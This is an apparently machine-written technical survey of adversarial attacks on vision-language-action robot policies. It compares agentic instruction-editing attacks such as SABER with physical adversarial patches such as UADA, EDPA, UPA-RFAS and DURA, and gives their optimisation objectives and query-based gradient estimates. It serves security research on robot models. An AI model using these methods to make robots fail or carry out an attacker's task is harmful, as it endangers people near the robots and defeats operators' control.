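# Agentic attacks on vision-language-action models compared with physical adversarial examples prepared in advance

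## Vision-language-action models and the vocabulary of attacks

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Traditional robots divide that work among separate programs for perception, planning and control. A VLA model does all of it in one network, and an operator can command it in ordinary English. The type goes back to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023 after training a multimodal language model to output robot actions directly (Lee, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026).

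An attacker can tamper with either input, by putting something in front of the camera, such as a printed adversarial patch, or by changing the wording of the instruction. Researchers at first prepared these changes in advance, running one optimisation and keeping its result fixed. Since 2026, some have used a language-model agent that searches for the changes in several steps. How much the two kinds of attack differ depends on how the robot uses its inputs from one moment to the next.

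### One instruction through the loop

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" as its running example. A camera photographs the table, and the photograph passes through three components that all modern VLA models have, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). A visual encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors, a language-model backbone combines these with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for a robot arm.

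The output is usually a chunk, a short sequence of H future actions. Each action typically consists of seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. The robot executes the first m actions, which bring the arm a little nearer to the bowl. Then the camera takes a new picture, and the model computes the next chunk from it and the same six-word instruction. This repeats until the bowl is on the stove or time runs out. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rule that chooses the actions, here the VLA model, is called the policy.

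In its simplest form the equation for this closed loop is:

sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, π(oₖ, ℓ)), with oₖ = g(sₖ)

The index k counts the queries to the policy. The state sₖ consists of the positions of the arm, the bowl, the stove and everything else in the scene at query k. The function g is the camera, which turns the state into the image oₖ. The instruction is ℓ, the policy is π, and π(oₖ, ℓ) is the part of the chunk that the robot executes. The function F is the physics of the scene, which determines the next state from the current state and the executed actions. The equation omits that many real policies also receive the positions of the arm's joints, and that some draw fresh random noise for every chunk, so two rollouts from the same start can end differently.

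The instruction ℓ has no time index, which matters for security. Because the same instruction accompanies each new image, an attacker who alters the text once, before the start, alters an input to every later decision. Training does not prepare the policy for this. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that each demonstration pairs all of its timesteps with the same instruction.

An experiment without an attacker gives an idea of how much harm the repetition does. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenVLA one of four phrasings of each instruction, three of them unfamiliar. When they drew the phrasing once and kept it for the whole rollout, success fell by 27.2 percentage points. When they drew a new phrasing at every query, it fell by 19.2 points, since a bad phrasing then spoiled only one step rather than the whole attempt.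 The confidence intervals of the two figures overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

The loop also carries errors forward. If the gripper closes two centimetres beside the rim of the bowl, the next image shows a tipped bowl, and the policy has to act on a scene that may be rare in its demonstrations. Puthumanaillam and colleagues compare the attacked rollout with a reference rollout and show that, after K queries, the distance between the two final states is at most a constant times a weighted sum of the action errors, in which the error at query k has the weight α^(K−1−k). The factor α measures how strongly a deviation can grow from one query to the next. With α = 1.1 and 20 queries, the first error weighs about six times as much as the last. The proof assumes that small differences in state or action have proportionate effects, which may not hold well for a gripper that either catches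 the rim or misses it. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the actual drift may be smaller because a policy that receives a new picture after every few movements can correct itself.

### How the models produce actions

Designs differ most in the decoder. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, divides the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and outputs one token per dimension to indicate the bin, much as a chatbot outputs words. It produces one action per query, while its variant OpenVLA-OFT outputs chunks of eight actions as continuous numbers.

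Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 use flow matching. Their decoder starts from random numbers and shifts them, in a few steps, towards a chunk of actions that suits the image and the instruction. Diffusion, a related method, starts with a random chunk and removes noise from it step by step. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, pairs a vision-language model that plans with a fast action model that turns the plans into continuous movement, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia debuts open humanoid robot foundation model* (2025).

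Some policies add a reasoning stage between input and movement. DeepThinkVLA, which Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, first generates a short text about the scene and the next motion. It then decodes ten actions from the image, the instruction and that text, and repeats both stages ten steps later. The reasoning text is therefore a third input, which anyone who can interfere with the software running the policy can alter. When Trinh and colleagues swapped the names of objects in this text but left the instruction unchanged, success on the commanded tasks fell by 20.8 points.

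None of these models is the newest of its line. Anyone can still download π0 and π0.5, but Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that customers would access the company's latest models through a hosted service. In November, Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reported on GR00T 2, which predicts the next few seconds of video and the movements that will produce what it shows. Nvidia has promised to release the weights in December. OpenVLA has fallen behind in ability. In tests by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, it completed 76.5% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 94.2% for π0.5 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT.

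Attack research has stayed with the older open models, presumably because laboratories can run them thousands of times on their own machines. Puthumanaillam and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, π0.5 and GR00T N1, among others. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests an agentic attack on models including π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. It is not yet known whether these results carry over to a model like GR00T 2, which works on a different principle.

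### The four LIBERO suites

Both studies ran their simulated attacks on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 robot-arm tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another. Three suites of ten tasks vary only the spatial arrangement, only the object or only the goal. The other hundred tasks mix all three, and ten long ones form the suite now known as Long. Every task comes with an instruction, 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm, and a formal condition for success. In the task with the bowl and the stove, the bowl must rest on the stove's cooking area, which the simulator checks automatically.

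Trinh and colleagues worked out the structure of the suites from the benchmark's task files. Li, Tan and colleagues measured how that structure affects a policy's behaviour by giving the policy the instruction for a different task without changing the scene or the condition for success. The share of success lost is an upper limit on the share that depended on the instruction, since a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that would have succeeded with none.

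| Suite | Scenes | What differs between tasks | What the instruction must supply | Share of π0.5's success that depended on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | Starting positions of the objects | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 27% |
| Object | 10 | The object to fetch and the objects around it | Which object goes in the basket | 67% |
| Goal | 1 | The goal only | The goal itself | 100% |
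| Long | 9 | Scene and goal, mostly with two conditions | Little, because the scene nearly fixes the task | 39% |

In Spatial and Object, each arrangement belongs to one task, so a policy can infer much of the task from the image. OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the right object in 96% of Object rollouts when the instruction named the wrong one. Older policies rely less on this shortcut. OpenVLA's success on Spatial dropped from 85.6% to 2.4% under a wrong instruction. The figure for Long needs more caution than the others because its wrong instructions describe tasks the robot cannot do in the scene.

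In Goal, only the instruction distinguishes one task from another, and several later results depend on this. The task files list ten goals for one scene with one set of objects. Opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting the bowl on the plate are all possible from the same starting picture. All three policies that Li, Tan and colleagues tested scored zero when given a wrong instruction.

A score of zero could just mean that the wrong instruction broke the policy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) rules that out for OpenVLA-OFT. Its experiment of 21,350 rollouts across the suites also checked whether the robot completed the task in the substituted instruction, and on the Goal suite it did.

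*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) cites a success rate of 11.4% for π0.5 on Goal with a blank instruction. LIBERO-trained policies tend to carry out some default task when the instruction is empty, which could explain this figure, because a policy that always performed the same one of ten tasks would succeed about 10% of the time.

This makes Goal the most informative suite for text attacks. It is also the easiest suite in which to request a different outcome, because the arm can reach every alternative goal. A policy that withstands altered instructions on Object may be making little use of them. An average over all four suites mixes cases where the policy needs the instruction with cases where it may not. A policy cannot ignore the image in the same way. On Goal, degrading the camera picture cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 11% with the instruction unchanged.

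### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, usually in a way that a person would overlook or think harmless. A one-letter typo in "stove" that makes the robot miss the stove would be an adversarial example if an attacker had chosen it for that effect.

The definition should include the purpose because VLA models also fail on changes that nobody optimised. In tests by Li, Tan and colleagues, an ordinary paraphrase lowered OpenVLA's success on Spatial by 38 points, and typing errors and odd capitals lowered it by 28.8. On Goal, a paraphrase lowered success by 36.8 points for OpenVLA, 10.4 for OpenVLA-OFT and only 7.2 for π0.5. A study of adversarial instructions therefore needs a control with unoptimised edits of similar size. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of the damage comes from the attacker's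 search and how much from the policy having been trained on only ten sentences.

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows, what they can change, what resources they have and what they want. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use one in which the attacker wants the robot to put the bowl on the plate and may change a few characters of the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" before the robot starts, but may not touch the scene or the model. The attacker may also test candidate wordings beforehand on the same policy in the same scene, which is a considerable advantage that isn't visible in the finished attack.

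*White-box access* means the attacker has the victim model's weights and gradients. Someone who has downloaded π0.5 can calculate which pixels to change so that the gripper veers away from the bowl. An attacker with *black-box access* has neither, and can only submit an instruction and watch where the bowl ends up. Wu and colleagues study a black-box attacker that learns only from rollouts. The amount of information available under black-box access varies. An attacker who can record the policy's numerical actions at every query learns more than one who only finds out whether the task succeeded.

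In an *untargeted attack*, the attacker wants the robot to fail in any way, such as dropping the bowl on the floor or never lifting it from the table. In *task redirection*, the attacker wants the robot to complete a different task, such as putting the bowl on the plate instead of the stove. Redirection is harder because the arm still has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release correctly to complete the attacker's task. Papers use these terms differently. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as inducing "targeted behavioral degradation", by which they mean failed tasks, needlessly long rollouts, or more collisions and other constraint violations. None of these outcomes requires the robot to complete a different task, so their attacks are untargeted in the terms used here.

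An attack *transfers* when it succeeds on a model or task other than the one it was built on. For example, an instruction edit transfers if an attacker finds it using a downloaded copy of π0.5 and it also stops a robot running GR00T N1.5. Transfer matters most for models that a company hosts on its own servers. Outsiders cannot compute gradients on these models, so they must either use black-box queries to the service or build the attack on an open model and hope it transfers.

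## What makes an attack agentic or single-shot

An agentic attack comes from a system that works in steps, choosing each from several kinds and using the results of earlier ones. A single-shot attack reaches the robot as one fixed change, however much computation went into finding it. An attack can be both, because "agentic" describes how someone finds the attack and "single-shot" describes how they use it. SABER, built by Wu and colleagues, is an example. Its language-model agent edits an instruction over several turns, and the robot then follows the finished text from start to end.

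A comparison of "agentic" with "single-shot" attacks mixes at least five differences: what searches for the attack, what feedback the search receives, how many changes the attacker makes at deployment, whether later changes depend on what the robot does, and which input the attacker changes.

### Five axes

Some attacks apply a fixed rule, such as replacing every noun with a synonym, and do not search. A gradient method repeatedly calculates and makes the small change to pixels or words that would most increase the policy's error. An evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, alters them at random and keeps the best. At each turn, a language-model agent chooses what kind of edit to try and where, based on the results of its earlier edits.

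The boundary around "agentic" is a little blurred. Evolutionary search builds on earlier results, as agentic attacks do, but it usually repeats one kind of step. Asking a chatbot once for a misleading paraphrase is not agentic, even though it uses a language model. An attack can also be agentic without a language model, for example if a program has learned which of several editing operations to apply next.

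Feedback during construction may be absent, or it may come from recorded images or from full rollouts. Li, Yin and colleagues write the gradient search for an adversarial prompt roughly as follows:

δ* = argmin_δ E_o[ L(π(o, ℓ ⊕ δ), u) ]

Here ℓ ⊕ δ is the instruction with the adversarial text δ added, u is the action that the attacker wants, L measures how far the policy's action is from u, and E_o is an average over camera images o. The physics of the scene, F, does not appear. An attacker can solve this problem with old recordings and never move a robot, but will not learn whether a wrong action at the first image still matters twenty queries later. A search on full rollouts scores the whole course of events:

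δ* = argmax_δ E[ R(s₀, s₁, …, s_K) ], with sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, π(oₖ, ℓ ⊕ δ))

The score R could be 1 if the bowl misses the stove and 0 otherwise. Puthumanaillam and colleagues apply a stricter test, in which the rollout must fail the original task and also end in the state the attacker chose. Each evaluation requires a complete attempt by the robot, whereas the first formula requires only a pass through the network for each image.

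SABER's agent gets feedback during both training and editing. Wu and colleagues train it with rewards from rollouts. When it later edits an instruction, it uses text tools, and the robot doesn't run the unfinished versions.

An analysis of changes made at deployment should count both the attacker's actions and the policy decisions they affect. Someone who tapes a printed patch to the table acts once, but the patch appears in every frame in which the camera can see it, so it can distort all 20 decisions in a rollout of 20 queries. An altered instruction can also affect all 20. The term "single-shot" is therefore accurate only as a description of the attacker's effort.

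The timing of an attack also matters for at least some victims. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests attacks on agents that use a learned model of their surroundings, and reports that perturbing every frame did the most damage. Sparser perturbations kept their influence only if they came often enough and early enough. These agents carry an internal memory from one frame to the next, which a corrupted image contaminates. A VLA policy that sees only the current image has no such memory, but its earlier errors can similarly affect later steps by changing the scene, for example if it has knocked over a bowl.

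Run-time adaptation means that the attacker chooses later changes in response to the robot. If δₖ is the change in effect at query k, a fixed attack has δₖ = δ throughout, while an adaptive one has δₖ = ν(o₀, …, oₖ), where ν is a rule applied to everything the attacker has observed so far. These observations may come from a different camera than the robot's. A light programmed to flash after ten seconds changes the scene during the rollout but does not adapt to it. A fixed patch is not adaptive either, because although it looks different in each frame as the camera or arm moves, the attacker makes no new choice.

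If an operator notices the robot behaving strangely and retypes the instruction, a single-shot text edit is lost, but an agentic attacker who is still present can alter the new text too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that success in a static, one-step attack does not show whether an adversary can exploit feedback or persist after a correction.

The last axis is whether the attacker changes the text, the image or the scene. Changing the text requires access to the source of the instruction. To change the image, the attacker must either access the camera's data or put an object in the camera's view. Moving the bowl changes the state s itself, and therefore the actions that would complete the task. A flat patch leaves the bowl and the stove where they were, so the original movements would still work if the policy chose them.

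The table places five typical cases on these axes.

| Case | What searches | Feedback during construction | Changes at deployment | Responds to the robot? | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Gradient method | Recorded images | One, before the start; acts in every frame that shows it | No | Image, through an object in view |
| Gradient-optimised prompt | Gradient-guided search over words or parts of words | Recorded images | One, before the start; acts at every query | No | Text |
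| SABER | Trained language-model agent, over several steps | Full rollouts in training; editing tools when writing an attack | One, before the start; acts at every query | No | Text |
| Patch optimised on rollouts | Numerical optimisation | Full rollouts | One, before the start; acts in every frame that shows it | No | Image |
| Attacker who watches and intervenes | A person or a program | The robot's behaviour, live | One or more, during the rollout | Yes | Scene, image or text |

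SABER and the gradient-optimised prompt are the same kind of attack from the robot's side, because both deliver one altered sentence before the arm moves. They differ only in how the attacker found that sentence. Optimising a patch on rollouts, as in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), provides richer feedback than an ordinary patch gets but needs no agent. Of the five attacks, only the one in which the attacker watches the robot uses a closed loop at deployment.

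### One sentence, two searches

Suppose a language-model agent and a random search both look for a variant of "put the bowl on the stove" that makes the robot fail. Both find the same sentence, the agent after three edits and the random search after 40,000 attempts.

If someone runs that sentence twice from the same starting scene, with the same random numbers inside the policy, the first image and the instruction are the same in both runs. The policy therefore chooses the same actions, and the physics produces the same second state. The same reasoning applies at every later query. The closed-loop equation contains the sentence but nothing about where it came from. If the policy draws fresh noise in each run, every outcome still has the same probability in both.

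The sentence itself therefore determines several properties that people care about, including how often it makes the policy fail, how odd it looks to an operator, whether it transfers to another model, and whether an instruction filter will catch it. A defender could distinguish the two attackers only by observing how they constructed the sentence, for instance if both had to send their queries to a hosted model and one of them sent 40,000.

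Agentic search, like any other search over instructions, also cannot do better than the best instruction that the edit budget allows. If p(ℓ′) is the probability that the instruction ℓ′ leads to the outcome the attacker wants, the limit is the highest value of p(ℓ′) among the allowed instructions, which depends on the policy, the scene and the budget. OpenVLA-OFT largely ignores the instruction on LIBERO's Object suite, so a better search over wordings would probably help little there.

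Agency can change how close an attacker gets to the strongest attack its constraints allow, and how much testing that takes. "Put the bowl on the stove" has 25 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and the space to choose from, there are 650 ways to replace exactly one character, 202,800 ways to replace two and about 40 million ways to replace three. If a rollout took one minute, an attacker could test every one-character replacement in eleven hours, but testing every three-character replacement would take 77 years. When the edit budget is small enough, exhaustive search therefore finds any attack an agent could find. SABER's budget is 200 character edits, several times the length of the sentence, so any search has to be selective.

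Which method needs fewer rollouts also depends on how many tasks somebody wants to attack. Suppose training an agent takes T rollouts, after which it attacks new tasks with almost none, while a separate search for each task takes q rollouts. The agent then needs fewer rollouts in total after about T/q tasks. An attacker targeting a single robot with a single job may never reach that number.

A better search can also improve coverage, the share of tasks, models or objectives for which it finds anything that works. Some published success rates measure coverage. Puthumanaillam and colleagues define theirs as the share of attackable episodes in which the search returns a valid instruction that works. Two searches could score very differently on this measure even if they returned identical instructions wherever both succeeded. Such a score can also overstate how reliably the instructions work.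 If a search tries 20 wordings once each, and each defeats the policy in 10% of rollouts, the chance that at least one works is 88%. Only repeated rollouts with the chosen wording would show that it usually fails.

Adaptation fits the thought experiment less neatly. Suppose an attacker nudges the bowl each time the gripper comes near, and someone records the nudges and replays them on a timer. If the start and the noise are identical, the robot again behaves identically. But if the gripper arrives a second later, the replayed nudge misses it, whereas an attacker who is watching would wait. Adaptation is useful because rollouts vary, and a fixed change can replace it only if that change works across the whole range of variation. An attack doesn't have to be agentic to adapt, since a person with a stick can do it. SABER is agentic but doesn't adapt, because it finishes its work before the robot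 starts.

### Whether cost is a side issue

A security engineer might object that this separation misses the point, because the attacker's resources are part of the threat model. A sentence that takes 77 years of rollouts to find is no threat, but the same sentence becomes a serious one if an agent can produce it in an afternoon. On this view, what matters most is how much effort the search takes and how much it covers, since everyone already understood how the robot behaves after a successful search. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support, as its recommendations for evaluating attacks include reporting the number of queries, the attacker's privileges and the effort of physical deployment.

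The objection is right about what matters to a defender. Agency can still matter even though, as the identical-sentence argument shows, it is not a property of the deployed attack. But anyone who values agency for its effects on resource use and coverage has to measure those effects against a non-agentic search with the same access and number of rollouts. A higher success rate alone would not be enough, since the agent might have had more feedback, a larger edit budget or an easier goal.

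In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same editing tools as SABER but no further training. On π0.5, SABER lowered task success by 16.7 percentage points and GPT-5 mini by 14.5, a difference of about one rollout out of the 60 in their test design. SABER had a clearer advantage in efficiency, using 21.1% fewer tool calls and 54.7% fewer character edits. Because both attackers are agents, the comparison shows the benefit of training an agent but not how much an agent improves on a simpler search.

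### Sequential attackers in reinforcement learning

Attackers that act step by step existed before VLA models. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers trained a second policy, rewarding it when the first failed. Such an adversarial policy observes the situation at each step and chooses the next disturbance. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. AP-MARL (2020) trains an agent to manipulate the other agents it plays with or against, and SA-RL (2021) learns through repeated interaction how to falsify the state that a simulated robot perceives. A strategically timed attack disturbs the victim only at the few moments when a wrong action would do the most harm. These attackers adapt at run time without any language model. SABER is mathematically similar, since Wu and colleagues also treat the attack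 as a sequence of decisions and train the attacker by reinforcement learning. Unlike an adversarial policy, however, SABER makes all its decisions before the victim begins to act.

### How the 2026 surveys classify attacks

Four surveys from April to August 2026 cover this literature, and none of them divides attacks into agentic and single-shot. The survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues comes closest to having a category for sequential attackers. They sort attacks on robot control first by access (white-box or black-box) and then into "optimisation-based" attacks and "adversarial policies". The adversarial policies include SA-RL and AP-MARL, as one would expect, but also recent red teaming of VLA models, in which testers look for inputs that make a robot fail. Examples are Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which generates instructions, its successor DAERT, which aims for more varied wordings, and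 *RedVLA* (2026), which they describe as physical red teaming on real robots. The category also includes LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting and camera position.

Most of these methods learn about the victim by interacting with it instead of computing its gradients. Grouping them by feedback is reasonable, but it obscures how they differ at deployment. SA-RL's attacker can choose a new disturbance at every step, whereas an instruction from a red-teaming tool normally stays fixed once the robot starts. LIBERO-Plus fits poorly by either criterion, because changing the lighting doesn't require an attacker who learns anything. The same survey also has a chapter on "agentic systems", where the phrase refers to the victim, a robot with memory, tools and the ability to modify itself. SABER is absent from the survey's table of attacks on robot control.

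Li, Yin and colleagues divide attacks into those at training time and those at inference time, and sort the latter by whether they work through language, vision or the physical environment. "Inference time" refers to use on the finished model, so it includes both a prompt optimised a month earlier and an intervention during the rollout. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) systematises 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots, and records each attack's target, stage of the robot's life cycle, mechanism, access and effect. The mechanism could in principle include the method of search, but *SoK* has no separate attribute for that or for adaptation during a rollout.

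Liu, Guo and colleagues come closest to classifying attacks along separate axes. They separate the point where an attack first enters the system from the mechanism the attacker uses, because a single mechanism can enter at several points. Their list of 58 attacks is also the only place in the four surveys where "agentic" describes an attacker. It gives the label "Agentic Black-box Attack" only to SABER, although their general list of mechanisms has no such class. Other labels in the same column describe what the attacker deploys, such as a universal physical patch, so the column mixes search methods with finished attacks.

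Liu, Guo and colleagues' entry for SABER has other errors. It lists perception among the affected surfaces and describes the validation as "physically transferable", but Wu and colleagues changed only text and tested only in simulation. SABER's unique label is also not good evidence that it was the only agentic attack among the 58. RoboPAIR, which automates the search for prompts that make a language-model-controlled robot behave dangerously, comes close to the definition, but Liu, Guo and colleagues label it an automated jailbreak.

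## Physical patches and objects made before the robot starts

An attacker can change a robot's image input without tampering with its software by leaving something in the camera's view. The technique comes from research on image classifiers, networks that name what a photograph shows. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered photographs in ways people barely notice, printed them and photographed the prints with a phone. The classifier still misread many of the photographed prints.

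Changes of this kind tended to stop working when the viewing angle changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues addressed that problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) with a method they named expectation over transformation. It optimises the pattern for the average of many random views instead of a single one. For a patch δ and a VLA policy π, it solves

δ* = argmax_δ E_{o,T}[ J( π(o ⊕ T(δ), ℓ) ) ]

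Here o is a camera image, T is a random transformation such as a rotation or a shift, and o ⊕ T(δ) is the image with the transformed patch pasted in. J measures the damage to the policy's action. In practice, a computer samples a batch of random transformations, calculates how the patch's pixels should change for each one, and applies the average change. A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly. Athalye and colleagues used the method to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most directions.

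Brown and colleagues used the same idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) to make a universal patch, a sticker that made a classifier output "toaster" whatever else was in the picture. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, which made a classifier label it as a speed-limit sign, even in video from a moving car.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier's single answer for a picture is wrong. A robot makes many small movements and can correct some of its mistakes, so an attacker also has to decide what kind of wrong movement to aim for.

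### Three objectives for a robot arm

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, were among the first to attack VLA models with a patch. They attacked OpenVLA, whose neighbouring action bins differ by only about 0.007. An attack that only makes the model choose a wrong bin may therefore change the movement too little to matter, so they designed three objectives that account for how the arm moves.

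The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) aims for the largest possible error. For each attacked dimension i, it takes the end of the permitted range that lies farther from the correct value. If the correct movement is slightly to the left, this is the strongest permitted movement to the right. The choice of a single bin doesn't provide a smooth gradient, so UADA uses the average of all bin values v_b, weighted by the probabilities p_b that the model gives them:

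L_UADA = E[ Σᵢ (Σ_b p_b v_b − yᵢ^far)² ]

Minimising this loss shifts the model's probabilities towards the wrong extreme.

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) uses only the three numbers that move the gripper through space. If a is the correct movement and a′ is the movement under attack, it minimises

L_UPA = E[ α cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖ ]

The first term is smallest when the gripper moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the second shrinks as the two movements grow further apart. The constants α and β set the relative weights of direction and distance.

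In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker chooses a value for one or more action dimensions and trains the patch to make the model output it. The main experiments used zero, which should keep the arm from moving along the chosen axis. Although TMA targets a specific action value, Wang and colleagues counted a rollout as successful if the robot failed its original task, so in the terms used here they measured an untargeted attack.

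All three attacks use the same optimisation. It starts from random pixels, pastes the patch into recorded images with random skews and rotations, and updates the patch by backpropagating the gradient of the objective through the whole network. Backpropagation requires white-box access. UADA and UPA also need the correct action for each image, which the recorded demonstrations supply.

### What the 100% and the 43% measure

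Wang and colleagues report failure rates of 100% in simulation and 43% in the real world. The simulated figure comes from using UADA on OpenVLA's three movement dimensions, with 500 rollouts in each LIBERO suite. The software pasted the patch, about 5% of the picture, into every simulated camera image at a fixed place where it covered neither the robot nor the objects. Without a patch, OpenVLA still failed 23.5% of rollouts, including 46.3% in the Long suite, so the attack accounts for roughly three quarters of the failures.

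A simpler patch, which Wang and colleagues trained only to push the model off the correct bin, did almost as well, with a failure rate of 99.5%. UADA's advantage was clearer in the size of the errors, which averaged 17.9% of the largest possible error, compared with 11.4% for the simpler patch. These moderate errors were enough to cause failure because they recurred at every step of the loop.

The methods differ more on a second set of patches. Wang and colleagues built these from photographs of real robots in the BridgeData V2 collection, using the general version of OpenVLA, and pasted them into LIBERO's simulated images. UADA still caused 100% failure, but the simpler attack fell to 78.8% and UPA to 70.7%. The paper labels these results "physical", although the test took place in simulation.

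The 43% comes from 100 trials on a real arm, a Universal Robots UR10e with one fixed webcam, given instructions such as "put the carrot on the plate". Wang and colleagues used only tasks that the model could already do, so unlike the simulated 100%, this figure excludes tasks the model couldn't do anyway. With 100 trials, sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 53%. The paper doesn't give the size or position of the patch in these trials, or a failure rate with a harmless patch in the same place. The patch may therefore not have caused all of the failures, since the model sometimes fails at tasks it can usually do.

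The patches were less effective against LLaRA, a different kind of robot model. Wang and colleagues pasted them into its input images at four levels of difficulty. Even the most harmful of the eight patches at each level raised the failure rate only from 10.0% to 16.3%, from 11.9% to 27.2%, from 20.8% to 29.2% and from 66.2% to 76.4%. Some patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on one type of robot, seen from a few camera positions, learn to rely on the arm's appearance, and that the patches imitate it.

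### Building a patch with less access to the victim

An attacker needs fairly privileged access to get every weight of the victim model and the correct action for every image. Later studies removed the need for some of this information.

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), described in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), needs only the encoders, the parts of the model that turn the image and the instruction into vectors. It aims to make the vectors of the patched image as different as possible from those of the clean image, and to change how closely the image vectors match the vectors of the instruction's words. For example, the part of the picture showing the bowl would no longer match "bowl" as it did before. Neither aim involves actions, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the robot moves or how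 the model encodes its movements.

Xu and colleagues tested EDPA by pasting patches into simulated images, with 500 rollouts per suite and three repetitions. OpenVLA failed every rollout. Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA-OFT failed 64.8% of rollouts and π0 failed 46.1%. These two models also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues could not work out how one patch on the table would look to both cameras. They instead placed a separate patch in each camera's image independently, which no single printed object could reproduce. Only the method is "model-agnostic", since they made new patches for each victim model with that model's own encoder.

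Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, go further and use nothing from the victim at all. They build a patch on one open model, the surrogate, and rely on transfer. Their attack is called UPA-RFAS, and the argument for it is that different VLA models represent images in similar ways. If a matrix A converts the surrogate's image features into the victim's, with an error that changes by at most ε when the patch appears, then

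‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δz‖ − ε

where Δz is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and Δg is the change in the victim's. A large enough disturbance of the surrogate must therefore also disturb the victim.

The strength of the bound depends on σ_min(A), the smallest factor by which A scales features in any direction. If σ_min(A) is close to zero, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Lu and colleagues find that a linear conversion explains about 65% of the variation in the victim's features and that the best-matched directions agree almost perfectly. These results support the general idea, but σ_min(A) depends on the worst-matched direction. The bound also applies to features, not the robot's movements, so the evidence for transfer is mainly experimental.

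The experiments used OpenVLA as the surrogate and 100 LIBERO rollouts per suite, with the patch pasted into the images. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, the patch lowered average success from 98.25% to 5.75%, compared with 41.25% for the best patches made with Wang and colleagues' objectives. When Lu and colleagues instead built the patch from real-robot photographs, a setting they too call "physical", success fell to 40.25%, compared with 65% for the best older patch.

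OpenVLA-OFT is closely related to the surrogate, and the results suggest that similarity affects transfer even within this family. In one experiment, the surrogate was OpenVLA trained on Long, and the victims were OpenVLA-OFT models trained on one suite each. The older UADA patches left task success at only 3% to 4% on Long, but at 87% to 94% on Spatial. Lu and colleagues also report transfer to π0, which has a different backbone and training data, and describe it as the hardest case.

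UPA-RFAS adds several components to the feature disturbance. One draws the model's attention to the patch, another gives the patch a misleading meaning, and a third adds faint noise during optimisation so that the patch is optimised against a more robust surrogate. Removing any one of these raised the victim model's success rate by at most two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 400 rollouts. Removing the feature disturbance raised it from 61.5% to 85.75%, so the disturbance seems to account for most of the attack's effect.

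In an attack from October 2026, the attacker has access only to the vision-language model from which the developers built the victim model. Robot developers often start from a public model, as Physical Intelligence did with Google's PaliGemma for π0, because they have far less data than the makers of such models. Training on robot data then changes the weights, so the attack depends on how much of the original model's way of representing images survives. If much of it does, keeping the finished robot model secret offers little protection.

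### Queries instead of gradients

An attacker who can query the victim model doesn't have to rely on transfer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, which can build a patch using only the numerical actions the model returns, a more informative kind of black-box access.

DURA also tries to make the patch look like an ordinary picture. It starts with a harmless image, converts it to the compressed form that an image-generating diffusion model uses, and partly covers it with noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. After each step, DURA changes the picture slightly so that the robot's predicted action moves closer to one the attacker chose, such as standing still. It also keeps the picture close to what the diffusion model would have produced from the harmless image without these changes.

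With white-box access, the direction of each change comes from the gradient. Without it, DURA makes N randomly altered versions of the picture, pastes each into a batch of scenes, queries the victim and estimates the direction as

g = (1/N) Σₖ (Lₖ − b) c εₖ

In this formula, εₖ is the random alteration in version k, Lₖ is the loss, which measures how far the resulting actions are from the attacker's target, b is a baseline such as the average loss, and c is a constant that depends on the noise level. Alterations whose loss is above the baseline get a positive weight, and those below it get a negative one. DURA then subtracts a multiple of g from the picture, which moves it away from the high-loss alterations and towards the low-loss ones.

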